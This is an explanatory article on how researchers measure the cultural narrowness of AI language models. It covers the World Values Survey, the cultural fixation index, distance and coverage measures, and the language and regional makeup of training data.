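# Measuring how much of human culture AI models represent, and which populations they leave out

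## What it means for AI output to be culturally narrow

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them for facts, but also for advice, stories and opinions, where a good answer often depends on the person's society. Cultural homogeneity is the degree to which a model's outputs leave out the variation in values, practices and knowledge found across human societies. To measure it, researchers need a record of what people in many societies think and do, and a way to compare model output with that record.

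People in different cultures can judge the same marriage dilemma differently. A family has found a match for a grown child. The proposed spouse is educated, financially stable and from a respected family, but the child feels no emotional connection. The family replies that feelings grow after commitment, and has already begun making plans. In much of South Asia, relatives still arrange most marriages, and many people there would give the family's judgement great weight. In Sweden or the United States, most people would consider the lack of connection reason enough to refuse.

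Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to three leading models on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). When the user wrote in English and named a home country, the average score ranged from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany. The advice varied by country, but no country's average was in the collectivist half of the scale. A separate score for personal autonomy was near the maximum in all ten dilemmas, at 4.37 for Gemini and just above 4.6 for Claude and GPT-5.4. The test used only ten prompts, and the scoring models may have the same biases as the models they scored.

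### How a model acquires a typical answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and so picks up which words and ideas tend to occur together. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) illustrates this with the word "fjord". A model trained mostly on American text will probably link the word to cruises and the film *Frozen*, while one trained on the newspaper of a fjord town would link it to ferries, bridges and factories.

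In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, human ratings and written principles. Raters typically see a few candidate answers to a prompt and pick the best, and developers adjust the model to produce answers more like the ones picked. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that raters can only choose among the candidates they are shown. If some grieving users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but every candidate is secular, the ratings can't reflect that preference. Post-training may narrow a model that began broader. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for more plural chatbots, reports that models came closer to the human distribution of values before post-training than after it.

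Both stages leave a model with a default position, meaning the answers it gives when the prompt names no country, culture or persona.

### WEIRD populations and the map of values

Psychology had a similar problem before language models existed. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) that most findings about "human" psychology rested on a small and unusual part of humanity. They called these populations WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). A country can have some of these properties without the others. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia score countries on each property separately, and Japan scores high overall even though it doesn't count as Western.

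For evidence about everyone else, researchers mostly use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has surveyed national samples with similar questions in repeated waves since 1981. It has covered 120 countries over seven waves, according to King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023), though any single wave has large gaps. About half of the questionnaire overlaps with that of the European Values Study, so researchers often merge the two datasets.

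The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a cultural map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual freedom and tolerance first. Morocco and Bangladesh are low on both axes, and the Nordic countries are high on both. Most of Latin America combines traditional with self-expression values, and Russia combines secular with survival values. The two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on the ten indicators that Inglehart and Welzel analysed, but those indicators leave out much of what people ordinarily call culture.

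The questions behind the vertical axis include how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion can be justified, and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing (Institute for Futures Studies, *Inglehart's values*). In the marriage study, Jeripity Venkata compared the models' advice on marriage with item Q45 of the survey's seventh wave, taking it for a question about divorce. Q45 is actually the question about respect for authority, according to the data dictionary of the World Values Survey (2024). This mistake invalidates the study's figures for the gap between the models' advice and local opinion on marriage, but it doesn't affect the scores for the advice itself.

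### Four failures

"Culturally biased" can mean several different things about a model, and a test for one of them can miss the others.

The first is displacement, where a model's typical answer is far from those of most societies. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that fell in the Catholic European zone of the cultural map. Models can also default to their own picture of a society, which may differ from the real one. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found this for the United States. They asked four leading models to rate how acceptable everyday behaviours are, with and without naming a society. With no society named, three of the models came closest to their own estimates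 for the United States, and the fourth came second closest. But when the researchers ranked 90 societies by how close their actual survey answers were to these default ratings, the United States came anywhere from 4th to 24th.

Concentration means that the answers vary too little, wherever they are centred. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies to everyday chatbot requests, and some of the replies leaned towards one end of an axis of the cultural map. In every country, substantial numbers of people fell in each quarter of the map. The researchers also collected replies from 21 models. Nearly all the English replies fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter, and they matched only 41 percent of human preferences. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi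 some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

No finite set of answers covers everything people might say, so a fair test needs a human benchmark. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) defines coverage for open-ended writing as the share of human responses that a model's outputs come close to. It compares this with the share covered by a second human sample of equal size, and finds that the models cover less.

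Answers can also vary too little between societies. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models to predict the average rating of 150 everyday scenarios in each of the 90 societies, and compared the predictions with a survey of about 25,000 people. The predicted differences between societies were 43 to 49 percent as large as the measured ones. Within each society, the models spread their ratings more widely than the respondents did, so general caution with numbers does not explain the smaller differences between societies. The survey used convenience samples, mostly of students, but asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings specifically changed the results little.

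A model may also lack knowledge of a place, which is omission. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about official population and health statistics, with versions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the best model got 29 percent right for Nigeria, while the three strongest scored 66 to 79 percent on the British and American versions. Many of the Nigerian questions draw on a single survey report, so the test covers fewer independent facts than its length suggests. The gap is also confined to certain subjects. When the researchers extended the test to all 54 African countries, their best model correctly answered 96 percent of culture questions and 98 percent of politics questions, but only 26 percent of statistics questions.

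Distortion is harder to spot, because the model does produce content about the place. Rettberg and Wigers had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The stories included local details, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for Israelis and Palestinians. But most shared one plot, in which someone in a small town or village revives a fading community by reconnecting it with its traditions, often through a festival. Models can also distort a culture by giving an outdated picture of it. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared models' undated survey predictions with results from several years, and for more than half of the items, the predictions matched an earlier year's results better than the newest.

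These failures can occur separately. For example, Zhang and colleagues argue that their models know about traditional values but leave them out by default, which is concentration without omission. Uniformity is also not always a fault. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) notes that everyone should get the same answer about the capital of France, but that sameness is a failure when the task is to represent people fairly. Dhingra calls the harms in that case erasure and stereotyping, which correspond roughly to omission and distortion.

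### What stands in for culture

These studies all measure culture indirectly. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on the subject and found that none explicitly defined culture. Each paper used a proxy, something measurable that stands in for culture. Region was a proxy in 37 of the papers, language in 35, and both in 17. Many papers also chose a topic, most often emotions and values.

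Using a country as the proxy for culture hides the differences inside it. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs. On 132 questions, every region had a clear answer, but all five regions agreed on only 52 of them. The usual gift for new parents, for example, was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. The study probably overstates the disagreement somewhat, because it had five respondents per region and a strict rule for agreement that counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. National averages are still informative, since the regions of one country tend to cluster together on broad values.

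AI models can miss differences between societies that share a language. Eriksson and colleagues compared responses to the same Arabic questionnaire from Algeria and Saudi Arabia. The responses differed measurably, but none of the four models they tested reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic.

Survey answers leave out people's reasons for them. Anthropologists distinguish thin description, an outsider's record of what a group believes or does, from thick description, which includes the members' own explanation of why. A survey can show that parents in a country prize obedience in children, but not what they count as obedience or when they would excuse a child for disobeying.

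A test on a topic such as food or festivals measures only how well a model handles that topic, as the gap between the African culture and statistics scores shows. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no studies of how models handle kinship, time, spatial relations or what linguists call aboutness, meaning which subjects a community considers worth raising. Researchers also often overlook divisions such as caste, because they tend to borrow their social categories from Western debates about diversity.

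### Describing values and endorsing them

A model's output can state that most people in a country disapprove of divorce. It can also express disapproval of divorce or advise a user against getting one. Survey data can show whether the statement is accurate, but not whether the model should express the same view, which is a moral question.

Zhou and colleagues had five models, all now several generations old, answer World Values Survey questions in the first person. BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), were also 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights. Some models, for example, agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". The researchers judged the answers against Asian, Arab and African rights charters as well as the Universal Declaration, so the objection does not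 rest on a Western standard alone. A developer who widens the range of values a model endorses may therefore also widen the range of prejudices it endorses. Describing those values accurately and attributing them to the people who hold them does not carry the same risk.

Advice falls somewhere between the two. The person facing the arranged marriage may want to know how relatives will see a refusal and which compromises other families have reached, and a model can supply this information without taking a side. Matching the national average would not solve the problem either, because Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within every country they surveyed, and someone who asks a chatbot about a family's plans may already be among the dissenters.

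### Why the size of the gap matters

More than a billion people now use AI systems, so each percentage point of mismatch between models and their users represents about ten million people. Models give one-sided advice, as newspaper columnists do, but switching models helps much less than switching columnists when 21 models lean the same way.

Some evidence indicates that users pick up this leaning. Rettberg and Wigers cite an experiment in which Indian participants wrote in a more Western style when they had AI suggestions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites another in which people's writing remained similar to one another's after they stopped using AI. Both experiments studied writing, and neither shows that anyone's values changed.

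The gap is also too large for users to close by mentioning where they live. When Eriksson and colleagues named the society in the prompt, the models they tested still reproduced less than half of the measured difference.

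## Choosing a record of human culture and a way to measure distance

To measure how narrow a model is, researchers have to choose a record of human culture and a formula for the difference between two sets of answers. Either choice can change the result, so a figure for "cultural distance" means little unless researchers report both.

### What the World Values Survey includes

The latest available wave of the World Values Survey, the seventh, includes 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a guide to the survey from the German data archive GESIS. The wave covers Puerto Rico and twelve Latin American countries (Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela). It also covers four countries in South Asia (Bangladesh, India, the Maldives and Pakistan) and four in sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia,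 Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe).

The four South Asian countries hold about 95 percent of their region's people, mainly because they include India, while the four African countries hold only about a third of theirs. India joined the wave late, with interviews in June 2023, so any study that used an earlier release had no recent Indian answers.

Even in the countries surveyed, many people could not take part in their own language. The rules in Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues' *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set* require a translation into every language spoken by at least 15 percent of the population. In India only Hindi meets that threshold, and interviewers used only Hindi, the mother tongue of about 44 percent of Indians. In Pakistan they used only Urdu, the mother tongue of fewer than one person in ten. Interviewers in the Philippines, however, used seven languages.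 The survey also leaves out children and anyone living outside a private household, such as people in refugee camps, barracks or prisons.

Sample sizes vary much less than populations do. The minimum is 1,000 respondents for the smallest countries and 1,500 for the largest and most diverse. At those minimums, one respondent stands for about 80 people in Andorra and nearly a million in India.

Researchers can add countries by merging the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. The latest merged file has 92 countries and territories, but all 26 additions are in Europe or the South Caucasus. Those two regions account for 40 of the 92, while sub-Saharan Africa still has four. The merged file also has only 231 variables, compared with 613 in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey alone.

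The Integrated Values Surveys go back further, combining every wave since 1981. The European Values Study's notice to data users, *new dataset versions*, gives the total as 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories. Much of this coverage comes from old interviews. The World Values Survey has surveyed 12 sub-Saharan countries across its seven waves, but eight of them have no data in the latest wave, and Tanzania's answers date from 2001.

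An eighth wave began in January 2024. The World Values Survey (2025) aims to cover more than 80 countries and has called for volunteers to lead national research in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. Each national team has to raise its own money for fieldwork, which probably helps explain why so many poorer countries are missing. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports a grant of £1 million for the British survey alone.

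South Africa, which was absent from the seventh wave, has finished its interviews with a sample about three times the usual size, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. In the European half of the data, the first country started interviewing in December 2025, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025) shows fieldwork planned into 2027. For some time, studies will still compare new models with answers that people mostly gave between 2017 and 2022.

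### Regional surveys, ethnographies and lists of languages

Regional surveys fill part of the gap. Afrobarometer has interviewed people in about 40 African countries since 1999, and Latinobarómetro has covered most of Latin America since 1995. Both concentrate on politics, public services and the economy. They are good evidence of whether a model represents Ghanaian or Paraguayan opinion accurately, but researchers can't simply add the surveyed countries to the cultural map, because the surveys lack many of the questions it uses.

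Records of kinship, marriage and livelihood come mainly from anthropologists. George Peter Murdock turned written descriptions of societies into a table of codes, the Ethnographic Atlas, which covers matters such as whether descent passes through the mother or the father and whose family a newly married couple lives with. Murdock and Douglas White later chose 186 well-described societies for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, spacing them apart to avoid counting neighbours that had borrowed each other's customs as independent cases. D-PLACE is an open database that combines the Atlas with other coded datasets and with information on language and environment. eHRAF World Cultures contains the ethnographic texts themselves, with subject codes for each paragraph.

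These sources include foragers, herders and other peoples whom national surveys rarely cover as distinct groups. But most of the coded descriptions refer to life between about 1850 and 1950, outsiders wrote many of them, and each society usually has only one code per custom. A model whose account of Maasai life matched the Atlas would be badly out of date. The ethnographic record is better suited to testing the range of customs a model represents, for example whether its stories about families ever include a household organised around the mother's kin.

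Catalogues of living languages have by far the most entries, about 7,000. They contain no information about values, but researchers can use them to calculate what share of living languages a model's training data or tests include.

| Record | Societies | Dates | What it records | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, wave 7 | 66 countries and territories | 2017–2023 | Adults' values and attitudes | Most of sub-Saharan Africa; people outside private households |
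| Integrated Values Surveys | 118 countries and territories | 1981–2022 | Questions common to the two surveys | Recent answers for many countries |
| Afrobarometer | About 40 countries | Since 1999 | Views on democracy, government and the economy | Non-citizens; several countries in conflict or under tight political control |
| Latinobarómetro | Up to 18 countries | Since 1995 | Views on democracy, government and the economy | Cuba, Haiti and most of the Caribbean |
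| Ethnographic Atlas | Nearly 1,300 | Mostly 1850–1950 | Kinship, marriage, livelihood, political organisation | Present-day life; most industrial societies |
| Standard Cross-Cultural Sample | 186 | Antiquity to the 1960s | As the Atlas, with many more variables | Closely related neighbours |
| D-PLACE | More than 1,400 | Mostly 1850–1950 | The Atlas and other coded datasets | As the Atlas |
| eHRAF World Cultures | More than 300 | Mostly 19th century onwards | Full ethnographic texts | Peoples without a substantial ethnography |
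| Catalogues of living languages | About 7,000 languages | Regular updates | Speakers and locations | Values; differences among people who share a language |

### The cultural fixation index

Researchers also need a way to compare the populations in a record. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) adapted the fixation index from genetics. Muthukrishna explains the genetic version in Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us* using eye colour. If everyone in one population has blue eyes and everyone in another has brown, all the variation lies between the two groups, and the index is 1. If both have the same mix of colours, it is 0. The cultural version treats survey questions as genes and answers as gene variants.

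In the first of the calculation's three steps, the researchers reduced the answers to each question to at most four variants. For instance, they merged "very important" with "rather important", and "not very important" with "not at all important". People in some countries choose extreme options more readily, and merging the options keeps this habit from looking like a difference in values. It also keeps the index from distinguishing mild agreement from strong agreement.

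Next, for each answer, they divided the variance between the two populations by the total variance:

cultural fixation index = variance between groups ÷ total variance

Suppose 80 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another say yes to a question. With equal samples, the overall share is 60 percent. Each country's share differs from that by 20 percentage points, or 0.2, so the variance between the countries is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share saying yes times the share saying no, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The index for this question is 0.04 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.17.

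If a question has more than two possible answers, the formula first combines them, with less weight on answers that almost everyone or almost no one gives. Finally, it averages over all the questions.

The paper gives the index a maximum of 1, but its printed formula for categorical answers divides by the number of groups minus one, which would produce 2 for two completely opposed populations. The example above divides by the number of groups. Anyone who recomputes the index should test the code on two such populations.

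Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the method to 170,247 people in 80 countries, interviewed between 2005 and 2014. Some of the distances they found were:

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| South Africa | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Zambia | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| South Korea | 0.092 | 0.073 |
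| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Pakistan | 0.178 | 0.240 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Every distance from either country is below 0.3, so even the most distant populations give overlapping answers to most questions. The scale isn't linear, so a distance of 0.2 does not mean twice as much difference as 0.1.

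Cultural distance from the United States is also a poor measure of how Western a country is. Sweden is culturally further from the United States than India, Brazil or Zambia. Two countries can also be equally far from a third and still have little in common. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, and about equally far from China, but the distance between them is 0.261, larger than any distance in the table.

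To see how much the results depend on the choice of questions, the researchers repeatedly discarded a random half of the questions and recalculated the distances. The new distances correlated with the originals at 0.95 for the United States and 0.87 for China. The typical error was 0.013 for distances from the United States and 0.026 for distances from China. An error of this size is small compared with the full range of distances but larger than the gap between Brazil and Zambia, so the exact order of countries in the middle of the scale deserves little weight.

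The index also predicts some behaviour outside the survey. In countries culturally further from the United States, people returned fewer lost wallets, and those countries' diplomats in New York left more parking tickets unpaid. Cultural distance from China predicted much less. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest this may be because Americans are unusual by world standards, or because Western researchers have mostly studied traits on which other people look unusual to them.

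The same problem could also affect the questions. Each question counts equally, so topics with many questions have more influence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural and Psychological Distance* describes an online tool that sorts the index's questions into about 30 dimensions, nine of them political and two about sexuality. Researchers can use the tool to calculate distances on one dimension at a time. They can also update the index, as *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* did with answers from the seventh wave, keeping the old figures for countries without new data.

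Researchers already use the index to study AI models. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared what survey respondents in nine countries said matters most in their own culture with what three models emphasised when describing those countries. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both now old, the match was worse for countries further from the United States on the index. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend. Nine countries are few for detecting a trend, and the human benchmark may be flawed. An AI model sorted the survey answers into topics, and on average 45 percent of its labels were for architecture and physical spaces, which seems high for a question about "artifacts, practices or other attributes". The researchers checked 258 of the labelled answers, though, and found the labels 97 percent accurate.

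### Where distance measures disagree

Many studies of AI models use a simpler measure, the straight-line distance on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. Researchers project the model's answers onto the map's two axes and use Pythagoras' theorem to calculate its distance from each country. A model 3 units from a country on one axis and 4 on the other would be 5 units away. The map also shows the direction of the gap, such as whether the model is more secular than the country, which a single distance can't. But each country's position is an average over a handful of questions, so two countries at the same point can still differ widely on other questions or in how much their own people disagree.

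Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions of answers by measuring the least movement needed to turn one into the other, counting both the share of people who move and how many steps they move along the answer scale. It suits ordered answers, such as degrees of confidence. For unordered answers, such as a choice between four national priorities, researchers must first decide how far apart the options are, which the fixation index doesn't require.

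The choice matters most when a model gives the same answer every time. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, includes Kenyan answers about confidence in the healthcare system. About 40 percent of respondents had a great deal of confidence, 36 percent quite a lot, 16 percent not very much and 7 percent none. Imagine a model that always answers "quite a lot":

- **Difference in averages:** about 0.1 of a step on the four-point scale, so the model looks almost perfect.
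- **Wasserstein distance:** about 0.7 of a step, because most Kenyans chose something else.
- **Cultural fixation index:** about 0.13 after merging the answers into positive and negative, the same as the average distance between the United States and Nigeria.

The imaginary model gives the same answer as three-quarters of Kenyans, but its measured distance from them is still large because its answers never vary. Comparing averages can therefore detect displacement, where the typical answer differs from the population's, but it misses concentration, where the answers vary too little. A study that uses either of the other two measures has to ask the model each question many times, and should also report the average so that readers can distinguish displacement from concentration.

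Merging answers can also hide a real difference. In one hypothetical country, half the people strongly agree with a statement and half strongly disagree. In another, half mildly agree and half mildly disagree. The two countries have the same average answer, and their merged answers are also identical, which makes the fixation index 0. The Wasserstein distance between them is one full step on a four-point scale.

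Different measures can also rank real countries differently. *Machine Learning Culture* trained classifiers to identify which of two countries a respondent came from, and treated higher accuracy as greater distance. The resulting distances correlated with the fixation index at 0.76 when measured from the United States and at 0.63 when measured from China. But the classifiers put India among the countries furthest from the United States, while the fixation index puts it closer to the United States than Japan is. They also put Sweden among the countries closest to China, while the index puts it as far from China as Egypt is. One likely reason is that a classifier can use any combination of answers that sets a population apart, while the index measures each question separately and averages the results. A conclusion about India that depends on one of these measures should be checked against the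 other.

### How weights change the verdict

A distance compares two populations. To describe humanity as a whole, researchers have to combine many distances, which requires deciding how much weight to give each society.

One useful summary is coverage, here the share of humanity living in societies within a chosen distance of the model:

coverage = population of the societies within the cut-off ÷ world population

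Suppose a model answered exactly as Americans do. No real model does, but the published distances and United Nations population estimates are enough to work out its approximate coverage:

| Cut-off on the fixation index | Share of the 80 countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 38 percent | 19 percent |
| 0.10 | 43 percent | 38 percent |

Moving the cut-off by 0.01 adds four countries but doubles the share of people covered, because India is one of the four. There is no theoretical basis for choosing one cut-off, so a study should report coverage at several cut-offs or plot it against distance.

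Weighting by person makes sense when asking how many users a model might serve badly, but it lets a few large countries determine the result. Weighting by society gives Andorra the same influence as China. This makes more sense when the aim is to represent the range of ways people live, but the result then depends on which societies the record includes. In the merged survey file, an average over countries gives more than 40 percent of the weight to Europe and the South Caucasus, which have about a tenth of the world's people.

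If each language counts equally, Papua New Guinea gets about 12 percent of the total weight, because it has roughly 840 languages, though it has only about 0.1 percent of the world's people. A model that worked well in only the 100 largest languages would serve most of humanity but miss nearly 99 percent of languages.

Countries are also coarse units. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average distance of 0.11 between regions of India, more than the distance between India as a whole and the United States.

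### The effective number of regions

Coverage suits survey answers, but for stories, images or recommendations, researchers often want to know how evenly the output is spread across regions. Counting the regions that appear at least once is a poor measure of this, because a region mentioned once counts as much as one mentioned a thousand times.

The effective number of regions corrects for this. It is the exponential of entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided. To calculate entropy, researchers multiply each region's share by the natural logarithm of that share, add the results and reverse the sign. If four regions have equal shares, the effective number is 4, and if one region has everything, it is 1.

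Suppose a model's stories are set in four regions, with shares of 80, 10, 5 and 5 percent. The entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.708 after rounding, and its exponential is about 2.0. The stories are therefore only as diverse as if they were split equally between two regions.

An even split isn't always the right target. If the world is divided into six regions (Asia, Africa, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, Northern America, and Oceania), Asia has almost 60 percent of the population. The effective number of regions for the world's population is about 3.4, and a model whose output matched that distribution would score the same.

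The number also doesn't identify the dominant region. A model that set 80 percent of its stories in the United States and one that set 80 percent in India could both score 2.0, so a study needs to publish each region's share too. The score also depends on the formula. Another common formula, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives 1.5 for the same invented stories.

### What surveyed countries leave out

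The 80 countries in the fixation index hold about 85 percent of humanity, so comparing a model only with those countries leaves out the other 15 percent. Nobody knows on which side of a cut-off those people would fall, so the imaginary American model's coverage at a cut-off of 0.10 could be anywhere from 38 to 53 percent. Publishing this range is better than assuming that unsurveyed people resemble their neighbours.

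The missing societies may also be more distinctive than the ones already in the data. Muthukrishna and colleagues expect the largest distances from the United States to grow as surveys reach more of Africa, the Middle East and the South Pacific. To compare countries, the researchers also had to drop questions specific to one region, such as those about a local trade agreement. A shared questionnaire therefore can't show what matters in only one society.

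The fixation index can compare any groups whose members have answered the same questions, so the data don't have to come from national surveys. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes a study by Handley and Mathew of four herding peoples in Kenya, which found that groups further apart on the index cooperated less with each other. Similar fieldwork could provide a benchmark for testing AI models on peoples who have no separate entry in any national survey.

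## Tracing where training text and human feedback come from

Researchers can also check whether the material a model learns from is narrow. They usually start with the languages of the training text, because software can detect them easily. They then try to identify which places the text comes from, which parts of life it covers, and who judged the model's answers during post-training.

### Counting pages by language

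Most large collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. For every crawl, Common Crawl publishes the share of pages in each language. Its software recognises only 160 languages, so nearly 98 percent of the world's living languages can't appear in the figures. The software can find up to three languages on a page, but the published figures assign each page only to the first. They also count pages, not words, so a one-line product listing counts as much as a long essay.

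A representation ratio shows whether a language's share is large or small for its number of speakers:

representation ratio = share of pages ÷ share of world population

A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. English made up 41.06 percent of pages in the March 2026 crawl, according to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' grammar and translation in 30 languages. About 1.5 billion people speak English, or 18.1 percent of the world's 8.3 billion, so the ratio is 41.06 ÷ 18.1, or about 2.3.

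| Language | Share of pages | Speakers | Share of world population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 percent | 1.5 billion | 18 percent | 2.3 |
| Hindi | Roughly 0.2 percent | About 600 million | 7 percent | 0.03 |
| Swahili | Roughly 0.02 percent (estimate) | 71–106 million | 0.9–1.3 percent | 0.02 |
| Amharic | 0.0046 percent | 57 million | 0.7 percent | 0.007 |

By these figures, English has about 340 times as many pages per speaker as Amharic, the most widely used language of government in Ethiopia. The Amharic share is for the August 2026 crawl and comes from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis of Common Crawl's figures. The speaker counts for Swahili and Amharic come from *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages. *AfrIFact* also lists 4.7 times as much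 Swahili as Amharic text in MADLAD, a cleaned collection that Google built from Common Crawl. The Swahili estimate assumes the same ratio holds for pages, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The ratio also depends on who counts as a speaker. Counting only native speakers raises Amharic's ratio to 0.011, based on about 35 million speakers, and English's to nearly 9, based on fewer than 400 million.

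*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) lists the shares of pages and speakers for several large languages. Dividing page share by speaker share gives 3.7 for Japanese and 3.6 for German, but only 0.65 for Spanish, 0.39 for Chinese and 0.17 for Arabic. English doesn't have the highest ratio when second-language speakers are counted. A language's share of pages seems to depend at least as much on its speakers' wealth as on their number.

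How much of the web is in English is disputed. The World Bank's Daniel Gerszon Mahler puts English at nearly half of all web addresses in *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). In *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026), the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet finds that only 22 percent of pages on the million most visited sites are in English. It argues that older methods overlook the other languages of multilingual sites. Even if the lower figure is right, models learn from the pages that a crawler has collected, and Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English.

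A crawl may contain a lot about a language's speakers even if the ratio for that language is low. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but Burkert and colleagues place it in their lowest tier for data, noting that the Philippine internet is mostly in English. To find Filipino text, an auditor has to look at where pages come from as well as what language they are in.

### Inferring region from web addresses

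The simplest clue to a page's origin is the country code at the end of its domain name, such as .ke for Kenya. In Common Crawl's 2026 figures, African country codes account for 0.61 percent of pages and European ones for 29.70 percent. Africa has about 19 percent of the world's people and Europe about 9 percent. Dividing each continent's share of pages by its share of people gives a representation ratio of 0.03 for Africa and 3.3 for Europe. The African share of pages has doubled since 2017. But 44.95 percent of pages are on .com or .net domains, which sites in any country can use, and most American sites are probably among them.

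*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using whole web addresses. It covers all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two cleaned versions of Common Crawl that developers use to train models. The researchers sampled crawl records from 2008 to 2026 and built a table of 1.3 million address patterns. They matched each pattern to the country most often supported by evidence such as the language settings a page declares. They then checked every document's address for an explicit country setting, then for a match in the table, and finally for weaker hints such as a country-code ending.

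This method found a region for only 7.9 billion documents, or 25.61 percent of the total. The researchers had high confidence in the labels for just 7.71 percent of all documents. Some regions had more than 100 times as much text as others.

No one knows the true region of billions of pages, so Al Ghussin and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 addresses from each confidence level with two other signals. One was the country where the page's server stood, and the other was the country that the page itself declared in its code:

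| Confidence in the region label | Matches server location | Matches declared locale | All three signals differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21.9 percent | 41.4 percent | 14.4 percent |
| Medium | 19.8 percent | 16.1 percent | 19.0 percent |
| Low | 17.1 percent | 9.6 percent | 22.6 percent |
| Weak hints only | 37.8 percent | 17.1 percent | 33.2 percent |

Labels with higher confidence matched the declared locale more often. But even the high-confidence labels matched it less than half the time, although the researchers had used similar declarations to build the table. The low agreement with server location is less worrying, because companies often rent servers abroad. The labels are more useful for rough comparisons between regions than for identifying where a particular page came from.

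Even a correct region label doesn't show who wrote the page. Al Ghussin and colleagues give the example of Egyptian recipes in Arabic on a .com site hosted by a French company. Nigerian journalists write for the BBC's Hausa service, which publishes on the British broadcaster's site. A travel company can put foreigners' descriptions of Kenya on a .ke site, and a content farm can fill a site at a local address with machine-translated text.

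Many regional collections also depend on very few sites. The researchers divided the text into locales, each a combination of a language and a region, such as Arabic in Egypt. In 34 percent of the locales they analysed, more than half of the documents came from one domain. In 83 locales, every document came from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm. A large page count for a place may therefore reflect a single website.

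### Spelling, captions and publishers

Spelling can indicate where a text comes from when its web address doesn't, especially in English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compiles 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", and counts how often each form appears in training data. Across six pretraining collections, American forms made up 73 to 87 percent of the matches for spelling and 61 to 75 percent for vocabulary.

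The researchers also examined 21 public post-training datasets, which contained 28.9 million matching words. American forms made up 76.17 percent of these words and were the majority in every dataset. Their share was highest, at 86.86 percent, in a group of datasets that record people's preferences between safer and less safe answers.

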